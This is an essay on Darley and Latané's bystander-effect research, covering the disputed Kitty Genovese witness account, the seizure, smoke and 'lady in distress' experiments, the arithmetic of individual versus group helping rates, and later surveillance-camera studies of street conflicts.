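# Darley and Latané's bystander experiments and their model of helping

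## The Kitty Genovese murder and the question it raised

In 1968 the American social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published two experiments on bystanders, people who witness an emergency and could help or report it. They found that people who have company, or believe that others are witnessing the same event, are less likely to act than people who are alone, and slower when they do act. Most people would have guessed the reverse, since more witnesses should mean a better chance that one of them is brave, competent or quick. The finding also went against the way Americans were explaining the notorious murder of Kitty Genovese in New York four years earlier, which had first led the two psychologists to think about witnesses.

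### The murder and the front page

Genovese was 28 and managed a bar in Queens. In the early hours of 13 March 1964 she drove home to Kew Gardens, a residential part of the borough, and a stranger named Winston Moseley followed her car. According to the District Attorney's later appeal brief, reprinted in part on the local-history website Old Kew Gardens, Genovese parked, saw Moseley and ran; he chased her for about twenty feet and stabbed her twice in the back on Austin Street. Her screams woke several neighbours, and one yelled from his window. Moseley went away, came back, found her at the rear of her building, and stabbed and sexually assaulted her. She died on the way to hospital. Police arrested Moseley within a week, and he confessed.

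The killing drew little notice until 27 March, when the *New York Times* put it on the front page. There were 37 witnesses in the headline and 38 in the text. The reporter, Martin Gansberg, opened by writing that 38 "respectable, law-abiding citizens" had watched for more than half an hour as a killer stabbed a woman in three separate attacks (reprinted in Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007, *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*). According to Gansberg, nobody telephoned the police during the assault, and one witness called after Genovese was dead. The number of witnesses seems to have come from a conversation between the city's police commissioner and A. M. Rosenthal, the *Times* editor behind the story, who turned the story into a short book the same year.

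Manning and colleagues, three psychologists at British universities, compared this account with the trial transcript and other legal documents. They also drew on years of work by Joseph De May, a lawyer who lived in Kew Gardens. The prosecution called five residents of the apartments overlooking Austin Street. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of these three reported seeing a stabbing. Irene Frost looked out, saw two people standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Andre Picq saw a woman lying down and a man bent over her, beating her. Robert Mozer saw a girl on her knees with a man kneeling over her. He testified that he shouted at the man, who ran off, and Picq's testimony supported his.

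After the first attack, Genovese got to her feet and walked slowly and unsteadily around the corner of the building. Someone who had just seen the attacker run away could have thought it was over. The second, fatal attack took place in a stairwell inside the building, where none of the trial witnesses could see. Manning and colleagues name Carl Ross as the only known witness who was in a position to see the whole course of events. There were two attacks, not three as the *Times* first reported and later corrected. The journalist Jim Rasenberger, in American Heritage's *The Myths Surrounding Kitty Genovese's Murder*, adds that the first attack lasted no more than a minute or two and that the back entrance faced only railway tracks. Thirty-eight people cannot have watched for half an hour, because for most of that time there was nothing to see from most of the windows.

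The number of people who saw or heard something is harder to establish. Nobody has produced a list of the 38. De May points out on Old Kew Gardens that a man who was half woken by a scream and fell asleep again would still count as a "witness". Rasenberger puts the number of eyewitnesses at six or seven. Charles Skoller, the assistant district attorney at the time, recalled decades later that his office found about half a dozen witnesses it could use. But he thought more than 38 people might have heard the screams, and said the prosecution kept two witnesses off the stand because their conduct was bad enough to distract the jury. The trial testimony therefore gives only a minimum number of witnesses, and it does not show that the neighbours were blameless.

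The only evidence on whether anyone telephoned the police in time comes from people's memories. In 2003 a former New York police officer, who was 15 on the night of the murder, swore in an affidavit that his father had called the station after the first attack. De May told WNYC Studios about a retired officer with much the same story, but in that version the boy was eight. Other residents told reporters in 1995, when Moseley was seeking a new trial, that neighbours had called. These accounts are plausible. New York had no 911 number in 1964, and officers at the local stations reportedly did not always welcome callers. A bar on Austin Street also had a reputation for trouble, which may have made complaints from that block easy to ignore. But Manning and colleagues do not think such late recollections are enough to accept or reject the claim that nobody called, and that seems right.

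The accounts agree that one neighbour, Sophia Farrar, went to Genovese after the second attack, but they differ on who called the police. Skoller recalled that Farrar called them herself and then ran to help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The urban legend of Kitty Genovese and the 38 witnesses* (2020), Farrar found Genovese in a pool of blood, shouted for a neighbour to call, and held her until the ambulance came. In 2016 the *New York Times* added an editor's note to its old article, conceding that later reporting had "called into question significant elements of this account". Rosenthal never stopped defending the original account, telling Rasenberger in 2004, "There may have been 38; there may have been 39."

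### Apathy, or the presence of other people

In the spring of 1964, clergymen preached on the Genovese murder, CBS radio broadcast a special called "The Apathetic American", and a writer in *Life* magazine concluded that Americans were becoming callous and immoral. Hardly anyone asked what the witnesses had been able to see. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) collected the explanations then in circulation: moral decay, alienation, the dehumanising city, existential despair, and "anomie", the sociologists' word for a weakening of shared norms. All of these placed the cause in the witnesses' character or in what modern life had done to it. Darley and Latané suspected that such explanations appealed partly because they were comforting, since readers who saw the witnesses as a different kind of person did not have to wonder what they would have done themselves.

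Darley was an assistant professor at New York University with a recent doctorate from Harvard. Latané, a year older, had trained at the University of Minnesota and taught at Columbia. Darley moved to Princeton in 1968. According to the Princeton faculty's memorial resolution for him, the reports of 38 witnesses started him on the subject. The resolution appears in *Honoring John M. Darley*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS).

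In *The "Myth" of Kitty Genovese*, Latané (2014) recalls a sentence in Rosenthal's book that he and his colleagues did not believe. Rosenthal held that all 38 neighbours just happened to do that night what each might have done alone on any night. This implies that the number of witnesses made no difference to what any of them did, which can be tested. Latané and Darley, working with Judith Rodin, Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, set out to test the opposite idea, that the number of witnesses, which had made the story sensational, had also contributed to their failure to help.

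Darley and Latané began with the conflict facing someone who sees a stabbing. The witness feels obliged to help, but also fears getting hurt, looking foolish in public, or losing days of work to police procedure. One neighbour summed up these fears by telling the *Times*, "I didn't want to get involved." A lone witness has to resolve the conflict knowing that any help must come from them. Darley and Latané pictured the witnesses on Austin Street seeing lights and figures in other windows, so that each knew others were watching but could not tell what they were doing. In that position, the duty to act and the blame for not acting are spread over everyone, which Darley and Latané called diffusion of responsibility, and each witness may suppose that somebody has already called for help. People could therefore fail to act without being callous. Darley and Latané hypothesised that the more bystanders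 there are, the less likely any one of them is to intervene, or the more slowly they will do it.

Latané also cited Moseley's arrest as evidence against the apathy theory. Police caught him because a neighbour in another part of Queens reported a burglary in progress. Latané thought the two neighbourhoods differed in circumstances, such as how many people were at home in the daytime, and not in moral character. Two incidents cannot establish that, since a daylight burglary and screams at three in the morning differ in many ways, but they are hard to reconcile with talk of an epidemic of indifference.

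### What the errors in the story affect

Darley and Latané accepted the newspaper account of the murder. Their paper opens by saying that at least 38 people watched from the safety of their apartments for more than half an hour and that none of them picked up the telephone. Five years after the murder, a Time magazine article on their work said that apathy and indifference were "not quite the answer", but it still repeated the claim that 38 people had passively looked on.

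The Genovese murder prompted Darley and Latané's question, but their evidence came from experiments in which students in New York faced staged emergencies. Their conclusion therefore does not depend on what anyone in Kew Gardens saw. Manning and colleagues, who have done as much as anyone to discredit the story of the 38 witnesses, make the same distinction. They call the bystander effect one of the most robust findings in social psychology and remark that many good discoveries began by accident.

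The errors weaken the attempt to explain Austin Street through the experiments. Frost saw two people standing together and went back to bed. By her own testimony she had not seen an emergency, so she might have done the same without other witnesses. Mozer also had other people around him, but he shouted. The psychologist Harold Takooshian sees the corrections differently. In APS's *Half a Century Later, Psychology Researchers Remember Kitty Genovese* (2014), he argues that whether there were 38 witnesses or 8, Genovese would have lived if inactive neighbours had responded. He is right that some people heard her and did nothing, but nobody can know that she would have survived. Explaining why people did nothing requires knowing what each of them saw and understood, and the surviving records cover only a handful of them.

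### Staging an emergency

Real emergencies make poor evidence on this question. They happen without warning, and nobody has counted the witnesses beforehand. Witnesses who did nothing have good reason to remember events in a way that excuses them. Emergencies with many witnesses also tend to happen in busier places, at different hours and among strangers. A researcher who used police files to compare them with emergencies that had few witnesses could not tell which of these differences affected whether people helped.

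Darley and Latané therefore staged emergencies. A student arrives for what sounds like an ordinary study, and partway through, something that looks like a real emergency happens, and the student could help. The other people present, or apparently present, may be confederates, who pose as participants while following the experimenter's instructions. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Bystander Effect* calls them hired helpers. Experimenters use confederates so that each student's companions behave the same way, with none calmer or more talkative than another student's.

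The experimenter then varies the number of witnesses, keeps the rest of the scene as constant as possible, and randomly assigns students to face the emergency alone or with others. Timid and bold students, and those raised in the city and in the country, should then appear in both conditions in about equal proportions. If the two groups behave very differently, the presence of others is the most likely reason. In 1964, people had many theories about the 38 witnesses but no comparison group of people who had witnessed the same thing alone.

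Darley and Latané recorded whether each participant responded and how many seconds it took. A yes or no alone would hide hesitation, and in a real emergency a two-minute delay can matter as much as a refusal.

No laboratory can stage a knife attack, so the experiments test milder events in which the helper mostly has to get up and tell somebody. Choosing what to vary also meant deciding what mattered in the case. The psychologist Frances Cherry, whose argument Manning and colleagues report, objected that Darley and Latané, by concentrating on the number of bystanders, left out a man's violence against a woman, which was at least as central to what happened that night.

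The *bystander effect* is the name for the result: an individual is less likely to help, or slower to help, when other witnesses are present or when the individual thinks they are. The effect concerns the *individual rate*, the chance that one given witness acts. A victim cares more about the *group rate*, the chance that at least one witness in the group acts. The two can move in opposite directions, and Darley and Latané gave the formula that connects them. If each of *n* witnesses acts with probability *P*, then each fails to act with probability 1 − *P*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *P*)ⁿ, and so

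group rate = 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lone witness helps half the time, but each of five witnesses helps only 20 per cent of the time. This is a large bystander effect, yet the chance that at least one of the five helps is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, so the victim is better off with five witnesses. If the individual rate drops to 10 per cent, the group rate is about 41 per cent and the victim is worse off than with a lone witness. The break-even individual rate is roughly 13 per cent. The formula assumes that the witnesses decide independently, which is reasonable for people in separate rooms who cannot see or hear each other. The assumption fails for people sitting side by side, because one person getting up or staying put can change what the others do.

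## The seizure experiment and diffusion of responsibility

Darley and Latané modelled the seizure experiment on the position of Kitty Genovese's neighbours. Participants had to hear an emergency, believe that a certain number of others were hearing it too, and be unable to find out how the others were reacting.

### The intercom

The participants were students in introductory psychology courses at New York University, most of them women, who took part to meet a class requirement. An assistant led each student from a long corridor into a small room and gave her headphones with a microphone attached. Over the intercom, the experimenter explained that the study was about the personal problems of college students in a high-pressure city, and that she would be discussing hers with other students. Everyone had a separate room, supposedly so that they could stay anonymous and speak without embarrassment.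 In fact the other rooms were empty and the other voices were on tape, which would have been impossible to hide in a face-to-face discussion.

The experimenter also said that an outsider might inhibit the students, and promised not to listen but to collect their reactions by questionnaire afterwards. This removed the person who would otherwise have clearly been in charge in an emergency. Since nobody would chair the discussion, a mechanical switch would turn on each student's microphone for about two minutes and turn off all the others. A participant who heard someone in trouble could not find out from the other listeners whether they had gone for help.

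The future victim spoke first. He said he was finding it hard to adjust to New York and to his studies and then, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures, particularly when studying hard or taking exams. The other recorded voices described their own problems, and the real participant usually spoke last. In his second turn, the victim made a few calm remarks, then grew louder and less coherent. He asked for help, choked, said he was going to die, and went quiet. Judges who listened to the tape thought he had clearly broken down by about 70 seconds into the turn. The tape cut him off at 125 seconds. A listener could have thought that his time was simply up and the switch had moved on.

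Timing stopped when the participant left her room. She could then see the assistant sitting at the end of the corridor, and every participant who came out went to the assistant. If a participant had not come out after six minutes, the experimenter ended the session and explained the deception.

Darley and Latané varied the number of witnesses only through the assistant's remarks beforehand and the number of voices in the first round. The participant believed that she was the only person listening to the victim, or one of two, or one of five. Because the other listeners did not exist, their calm or alarm could not influence her, whereas witnesses in the smoke experiment sat together and could see each other's reactions. Any difference between the conditions therefore had to come from her belief about who else was listening.

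### Who responded, and how fast

Darley and Latané recruited 72 students, 59 women and 13 men. They excluded two who had not believed the seizure was real, leaving 70. The comparison between group sizes uses 52 of these, all women. The other 18 took part in variations on the two-witness condition.

| Witnesses, including the participant | Participants | Responded by the end of the fit | Mean time |
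|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Eleven of the 13 lone witnesses had left their rooms before the victim's voice cut out, compared with only 4 of the 13 who thought that four others were listening. All the lone witnesses eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 per cent of those in the largest groups. Nearly everyone who responded did so in the first half of the six minutes, so Darley and Latané doubted that a longer wait would have led many more people to respond.

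Group size had a statistically significant effect on both the proportion of people who responded and their speed. People who believed they were one of five witnesses differed in speed from those in both other conditions, but the difference between one witness and two was not significant by itself. The percentages are rough, because in a condition with 13 people, one person's response changes the figure by nearly eight points. Darley and Latané analysed speed with a score meant to be 100 divided by the seconds taken. By that formula, the times they printed would give scores of at least about 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6, but they printed scores of 0.87, 0.72 and 0.51.

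The sex of the other witness made no detectable difference. Among women who believed one other person was listening, 62 per cent responded by the end of the fit, whether that person was a man or a woman. Men responded no faster than women. By the end of the fit, 69 per cent of the men had responded, in a mean time of 110 seconds. Darley and Latané had expected that people might see emergencies as a man's job. They later suggested that this applies to direct intervention, such as breaking up a fight, and not to fetching someone qualified, which anyone can do.

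In another variation, the second witness was a premedical student who said he sometimes worked in the emergency wards at Bellevue Hospital. If people leave helping to whoever is best able to do it, participants should have waited for him to act. All five participants responded, in a mean time of 60 seconds, but five is far too few to show that a competent bystander makes no difference.

After the emergency, participants completed personality scales covering anomie, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate other people), need for approval and social responsibility. None of the scales predicted who would help or how quickly. Of 16 personality and background measures, only the size of the community where the participant grew up correlated with speed (*r* = −0.26), with people from larger communities responding more slowly. This correlation may be a false positive, because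 16 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent, chance of producing at least one. A sample of around 65 would also miss most weak correlations. The results therefore count against the idea that helpers and non-helpers were different kinds of people, but they don't rule out some influence of character.

### Duty, blame and somebody else

Darley and Latané explained the listeners' delay the same way they had explained the inaction on Austin Street. They argued that witnesses shared both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and that each could assume somebody else was already acting. They added that members of a group often face little or no punishment for the group's failure, and that a second person going for help might only add to the confusion.

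Strictly, "diffusion of responsibility" means that bystanders share the duty to help and the blame for not helping. The belief that help is on its way is different, because someone could hold it and still feel fully obliged to act if it turned out to be wrong. The experiment does not separate the effects of shared duty, shared blame and this belief, because adding voices to the tape strengthened all three at once.

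Darley and Latané state in their abstract that the presence of other bystanders reduced participants' feelings of personal responsibility. They report no measure of those feelings and inferred the change from participants' behaviour. What participants told them afterwards gave the inference little support. Those in the larger groups said that they had been aware of the others but that this had made no difference to what they did. Participants also completed a checklist of 15 thoughts they might have had during the seizure, and their answers did not differ significantly between conditions.

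The participants' denials do not rule out the explanation. Each of them had been through only one version of the emergency, so she could not know what she would have done if she had thought she was alone. Random assignment let Darley and Latané compare participants who thought they were alone with those who did not, and they found a large difference. That comparison cannot show what participants were thinking, though, and a lowered sense of duty is only one possible cause of the delay.

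Of the 65 people who filled in the checklist, 20 ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake", although Darley and Latané had excluded only two for disbelief. They gave out the checklist after revealing the deception, which may have affected people's memories. Participants' remarks at the time are better evidence, and they suggest that most took the fit seriously. Many, thinking their microphones were off, said something like "My God, he's having a fit", and one complained that it was just her kind of luck.

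The participants who never left their rooms seemed upset rather than indifferent. When the experimenter came in to end the session, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. If anything, they seemed more upset than those who had reported the seizure. Darley and Latané's impression was that they were still deciding whether to help, rather than having decided against it. They would feel guilty if they left the victim to suffer, but going for help might make them look foolish, and it would ruin the experiment by taking them away from the intercom and break the anonymity that the experimenter had stressed. For a lone witness, the victim's need outweighed these concerns. Participants who believed that others were listening had less reason to feel guilty about staying, so the two sides were more evenly balanced and the decision was harder.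 This account is more convincing than one in which people ignore a duty because others share it, although it too rests on the researchers' impressions.

Later work has come closer to measuring responsibility directly. In *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency* (1970), a replication of the seizure study, people disposed to ascribe responsibility to themselves helped faster and more directly. But that disposition is a lasting trait, not a feeling that changes with the number of witnesses. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, measured the feeling itself using written scenarios. Participants who imagined being the only witness to partner violence felt more responsible for intervening than those who imagined other witnesses. The two groups hardly differed in what they said they would do, except that those who imagined other witnesses were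 more inclined to do nothing because it was not their concern. The number of witnesses can therefore change how responsible people feel, but the study does not connect that change to helping, and what people say they would do is weak evidence of how they would act.

There is also some evidence that the presence of others affects more than how people weigh blame. *Losing Control in Social Situations* describes a laboratory game in which players could lose points. People reported feeling less control over the outcome when another player was present. This held whether they had lost many points or few, so they were not simply shifting the blame for bad results. Nobody in the game needed help, so it would be a stretch to use the finding to explain the seizure experiment.

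### The victim's chance of help

The group-rate formula, applied to the proportions who had responded by the end of the fit, gives the victim's chance of help from at least one listener:

- one witness: 85%
- two witnesses: 1 − (1 − 0.62)² = 86%
- five witnesses: 1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ = 84%

Each listener's likelihood of helping fell by nearly two thirds, but the victim's chance of getting help from someone barely changed because there were more listeners.

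Help would have come more slowly from the larger group, though. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, a victim with one witness had about a 50 per cent chance of having been helped. With five witnesses the chance was zero, since nobody in that condition had yet moved. After the first minute the chances were high in all three conditions. Extending the calculation to the end of the session, when 62 per cent of those in the largest groups had responded, gives a chance above 99 per cent that at least one of five would act.

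Darley and Latané assembled these hypothetical groups mathematically from people tested one at a time, and the result for five witnesses is sensitive to small changes. It depends on 4 responders out of 13. With two fewer, the group rate would have been 57 per cent, and with two more, 95 per cent. Still, the general pattern does not depend on this one experiment. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, looked across studies in which witnesses could not see one another and found that the chance of someone helping rose from 80 per cent with one witness to 93 per cent with five. Stalder suggests that diffusion of responsibility may not be strong enough by itself to cancel the advantage of having more witnesses.

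### Street conflicts on camera

In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied whether bystanders help victims in real street conflicts. City employees monitoring surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, had instructions to record every conflict they noticed, from heated disagreements to serious violence. Of 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that showed an inner-city dispute clearly enough to code and began with no police or paramedics present. The average clip had 16 bystanders. Coders counted a bystander as intervening if they comforted or helped a victim, or tried to calm the conflict by gesturing, touching someone, getting between the parties or pulling an aggressor away.

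At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, and on average almost four did. The three cities did not differ significantly. Earlier estimates ranged from about 11 per cent in one set of police files to 74 per cent in another. Counting a calming gesture as intervention sets a low bar, but the films had no sound, so the coders missed anyone who shouted at the fighters to stop or warned them that the police were coming.

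Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10. Ten more bystanders would raise the average probability of intervention from about 91 per cent (odds of roughly 10 to 1) to 96 per cent (about 26 to 1). The estimate rests on comparing the large majority of clips, in which somebody intervened, with only 20 in which nobody did. Crowd size was also not randomly assigned, so larger crowds may have formed around different kinds of dispute.

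These findings do not contradict the seizure experiment. Philpot and colleagues point out that they did not test whether each bystander was less likely to help with others present than alone. If 16 witnesses decided independently, each would need only a 14 per cent chance of acting for there to be a 91 per cent chance that at least one would help. Lumen Learning's *The Bystander Effect*, an online textbook page, presents the camera study as contrary to bystander theory. That would be right only if the theory predicted that victims get less help from larger groups, and Darley and Latané's own figures did not show that by the end of the fit.

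Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) did measure the individual rate of intervention in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, using a separate set of films showing 764 bystanders at 81 police-reported assaults in central Copenhagen. The more bystanders there were, the less likely any one of them was to intervene. The researchers had expected the opposite, because other bystanders offer physical support when intervening is dangerous. About 27 extra bystanders reduced a given person's odds of intervening by almost three quarters, with the first few having the largest effect. Even so, somebody intervened in 85 per cent of the assaults.

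Many of the inactive bystanders may have stayed back because others were already intervening, so Liebst and colleagues do not assume that they were leaving the duty to others. Earlier camera research had suggested that about three peacemakers are enough for a typical street conflict, and these scenes had 18 people on average. This explanation is close to Darley and Latané's suggestion that a witness assumes somebody else is already acting, but people on a street can see whether anyone has stepped in, while the students at the intercom had to guess. Telling this "helping saturation" apart from diffusion of responsibility would require recording the order in which bystanders acted, which the Copenhagen analysis did not model.

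Knowing one of the people in the conflict mattered much more than the number of bystanders. It multiplied the odds of intervening by about 20, although coders may sometimes have inferred a friendship because someone stepped in. Men's odds of intervening were 3.6 times women's, which fits Darley and Latané's suggestion that the sexes differ more in direct intervention than in going for help.

Later camera studies have examined what prompts bystanders to intervene and how often they are hurt. Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard and colleagues, in *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* (2022), analysed 80 filmed conflicts and found that intervention was 19 times more likely once there was danger than before. More severe violence did not raise the likelihood further. The researchers add, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that the number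 of bystanders did not alter the effect of danger. The risk to those who step in seems modest. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) found that 3.6 per cent of 417 interveners were physically harmed. But many bystanders do something other than intervene. *Bystander action beyond intervention* (2025), which covers 67 conflicts in Amsterdam, describes people glancing over as they walked past, laughing, filming and cheering.

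A review of this research, *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, concludes that getting bystanders to intervene is not the key problem in more serious emergencies. The films support that conclusion for fights in busy city centres. They provide much less evidence about a medical emergency behind a closed door, where a listener who can't see the victim or anyone else who might help has to decide whether to get up.

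## The smoke experiment, pluralistic ignorance and audience inhibition

Participants in the seizure experiment knew how many others were listening but could not tell how they were reacting. Witnesses in a shop or on a railway platform usually can, and seeing others do nothing might itself discourage them from acting. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) tested this idea by putting students together in a room and letting smoke into it.

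### Smoke in the waiting room

The participants were male students at Columbia University who had agreed to an interview about life at an urban university. Each first went to a small waiting room to fill in a questionnaire. Once he had finished two pages, whitish smoke began to puff through a wall vent, and it kept coming. Within four minutes, there was enough smoke in the room to interfere with vision and breathing, according to Nida (2024) in *Bystander intervention and social psychology*. The researchers watched through one-way glass to see whether the student would leave to report the smoke. If he had not done so six minutes after first noticing it, they ended the session.

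Twenty-four students waited alone. Ten each waited with two confederates, who glanced at the smoke, went back to their questionnaires and said as little as possible if the student spoke to them. The other 24 waited in eight groups of three without confederates.

| Who was in the room | Participants who reported the smoke | Rooms in which somebody reported it |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | 18 of 24 (75%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
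| One participant and two passive confederates | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Three participants | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The 38 per cent usually quoted for the groups of three is the share of groups in which someone reported the smoke. Only 3 of the 24 men in those groups (12.5 per cent) reported it. That slightly understates their willingness to act, since once one man had gone to report the smoke, the other two had no need to. Even so, 12.5 per cent is much closer than 38 per cent to the 10 per cent of men who reported the smoke when they sat with confederates.

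By the group-rate formula, if each of three men had acted independently at the lone rate of 75 per cent, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or just over 98 per cent. Only three of the eight groups reported the smoke. The lone rate is an estimate from 24 people, but even if it were 50 per cent, seven of the eight groups should have reported. In the seizure experiment, larger numbers of listeners had roughly made up for each listener's reluctance by the end of the fit. In the smoke experiment, larger numbers did not come close to doing so, and a group of three was less likely to report the smoke than one man alone.

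A typical student who was alone looked up, stared, hesitated, walked over to the vent to sniff the smoke or feel its temperature, and then went to find somebody. All 18 lone students who reported the smoke did so within four minutes of noticing it. Only one of the eight groups had reported it by then. Nine of the ten men with passive companions stayed to the end. They coughed, rubbed their eyes, waved the fumes away and kept working on the questionnaire, and some opened the window.

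Students in company also took longer to notice the smoke. Of those who were alone, 63 per cent saw it within five seconds, compared with 26 per cent of those with other people. In the rooms with several people, it typically took about 20 seconds for the first participant to notice, even though there were more people to see it. Latané and Darley thought that students looked around freely when alone but, among strangers, kept their eyes on their questionnaires out of politeness, so as not to seem to be staring. The delay cannot explain why so few men reported the smoke, because the six minutes they had to report it began only when somebody noticed it. The delay may still have mattered indirectly, since men looking at their questionnaires would have missed one another's first look of surprise.

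### How calm spreads

Latané and Darley's explanation begins with the ambiguity of the smoke, which might have come from a fire, a radiator or an air conditioner. A person who cannot tell looks at how others are reacting. But people in public also try to appear composed, especially before they know whether there is cause for alarm. So an uneasy student keeps a straight face while he glances at the other two. They look calm, so he concludes that they think the smoke is harmless and begins to think so too. His own expression falsely reassures them in the same way. All three can end up dismissing the smoke, with no grounds for doing so except one another's faces.

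Latané and Darley called this social influence in their 1968 paper. Psychologists now usually call it *pluralistic ignorance*, an older term from research on attitudes that the two soon adopted. Strictly, only the groups of three real participants could show it, because the confederates were not uncertain and did not look to the participant for clues. Their calm could mislead him, but they were unaffected by his. The sessions with confederates showed how strongly two impassive companions can affect one person, and the groups of three showed that people can be impassive without being told to.

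The wish to look composed can also stop a witness directly. A student may still suspect a fire but not want to be the one who jumps up if the smoke turns out to be steam from a leaking pipe. This reluctance to act for fear of looking foolish in front of others is called *audience inhibition* or, by some later authors, evaluation apprehension. Nida gives the example of someone who steps out of a crowd to give CPR to an unconscious man, rolls him over and finds that he is only drunk, a mistake that is more embarrassing in front of a larger crowd.

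Pluralistic ignorance and audience inhibition are easy to confuse because both involve fear of embarrassment. In pluralistic ignorance, this fear keeps witnesses from showing alarm, and their apparent calm changes what each of them believes about the event. Audience inhibition can stop a witness from acting without changing that belief. Convincing a witness that the building is on fire should eliminate pluralistic ignorance and considerably reduce audience inhibition, since nobody looks silly reporting a real fire. But a witness who remains in doubt could still go and check if nobody were watching.

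People may also simply copy what others do. According to Stalder, Latané and Nida's definition of social influence in their 1981 review of bystander research included both conforming to others' inaction and reinterpreting the event because of it. Solomon Asch had shown in the early 1950s that a fair number of people will give a plainly wrong answer about something in front of them when everyone else in the room has given it. A student could therefore have stayed in his chair because the others stayed in theirs, whatever he thought about the smoke. We would need to know what the students believed to tell reinterpretation from conformity.

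### Steam, smog and truth gas

Latané and Darley asked the participants about the smoke afterwards. The men who had reported it said they had not been sure what it was, but it had looked strange and seemed worth looking into. Those who had not reported it had also been unsure, but all of them said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog, put there to imitate a city. Two men from different groups suggested, apparently without concern, that it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

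Latané and Darley relied heavily on these interviews when they considered other explanations. One was that company makes people less afraid. Research on people and on rats had found that being with others reduces fear even when it does not reduce the danger, and three men might also have felt better able than one to cope with a fire. Another was bravado, since young American men might have wanted to show each other that they could put up with the danger. Latané and Darley thought both explanations plausible but did not accept them, because the men had said that there was no fire, not that they were unworried by one or willing to put up with it.

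That reply depends on the men having answered the interviewers accurately. A man who has just sat for six minutes in a room full of smoke has a motive to say he took it for steam, since that is less embarrassing than admitting he didn't want to look scared. He might also have decided to stay first and concluded that the smoke was harmless afterward, to justify staying. Nearly all the men also said they had paid little or no attention to how the others were reacting. Latané and Darley did not believe them, given the difference in results between the conditions.

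People may be able to report what they believed while having little idea of what led them to believe it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued along these lines in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), citing bystanders' denials that others had influenced them as one example. On that view, the interviews are fair evidence that the men thought the smoke was steam, but poor evidence of why they thought so.

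Even so, the interviews do not show that interpretation alone kept people from reporting the smoke. One of the men who did report it said that he, too, had thought it might be steam, but that checking seemed a good idea. Suspecting steam therefore does not by itself explain sitting still. Something about being in company must have made checking seem less worthwhile or more awkward. Audience inhibition could have played a substantial part, but the smoke experiment had no means of measuring it separately.

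Latané and Darley doubted that diffusion of responsibility explained the result. Smoke threatens the person breathing it, and they found it hard to see how other people's presence could reduce a man's responsibility for saving himself. The argument has some force, but reporting the smoke would also have helped everyone else in the building, and any of the three students could have done it. A student could have felt fully responsible for his own safety and still waited to see whether one of the others would report it.

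A more damaging doubt is whether the men took the smoke seriously. Bickman (1969), in *The Effect of the Presence of Others on Bystander Intervention*, a doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York, found it hard to believe that people would sit quietly while a room filled with smoke, and thought it more likely that they had assumed it was part of the study. Some of the men did tell their interviewers that they had decided it must be an experiment. Suspicion alone cannot explain the results, because the lone students saw the same smoke in the same psychology study and three quarters of them reported it. But seeing two companions keep writing in the smoke may have made a student suspect a set-up. In that case, the others' calm would still have changed how the student interpreted the event, as Latané and Darley said, but the interpretation would be one that rarely applies outside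 a laboratory. Bickman also pointed out that it was unclear whether the participants were bystanders or victims. They were both, which makes it harder to use the experiment to study whether people help someone else.

### An injured woman next door

In *A Lady in Distress* (1969), Latané and Judith Rodin removed the danger to the participant. Male Columbia students came for what they thought was market research. A young woman met them, gave them questionnaires and went into the office next door, behind a folding curtain. A few minutes later they heard her climb on a chair, then a crash, a scream and moaning about her ankle, all played from a tape. The students could pull back the curtain, go around by the door, or just call out to ask whether she needed help.

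Of the 26 students who were alone, 70 per cent helped. Only one of the 14 who sat with a passive confederate did. When two strangers waited together, at least one of them helped in 40 per cent of the 20 pairs. If each had acted independently and been as likely to help as a student alone, the figure would have been 91 per cent (1 − 0.3²). Neither fear of fire nor a show of toughness explains this shortfall very well, because the students were in no danger. Most of those who did nothing said they hadn't known what had happened or had thought it was minor, much like the men in the smoke experiment.

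In another 20 pairs, the two students were friends. Somebody helped in 70 per cent of these pairs, a much higher rate than among strangers but still short of 91 per cent. Under the formula, these results are equivalent to each stranger having a 23 per cent chance of acting and each friend a 45 per cent chance. Latané and Rodin thought friends were less likely to misread one another's composure and less worried about looking foolish in front of each other. Both suggestions are reasonable, but people may also be less willing to leave a duty to a friend, so the comparison does not separate the three processes. It does show that the effect of a second witness depends a good deal on who that witness is.

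### Seeing and being seen

If calm faces mislead bystanders, alarmed faces should have the opposite effect. In *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?*, Darley, Teger and Lewis (1973) had students hear a crash as a workman in the next room apparently hurt himself. Some students were alone, and others worked in pairs, either facing each other or seated so that they could not see each other's faces. Ninety per cent of the lone students responded. At least one student responded in 80 per cent of the pairs who sat face to face, but in only 20 per cent of the pairs who did not.

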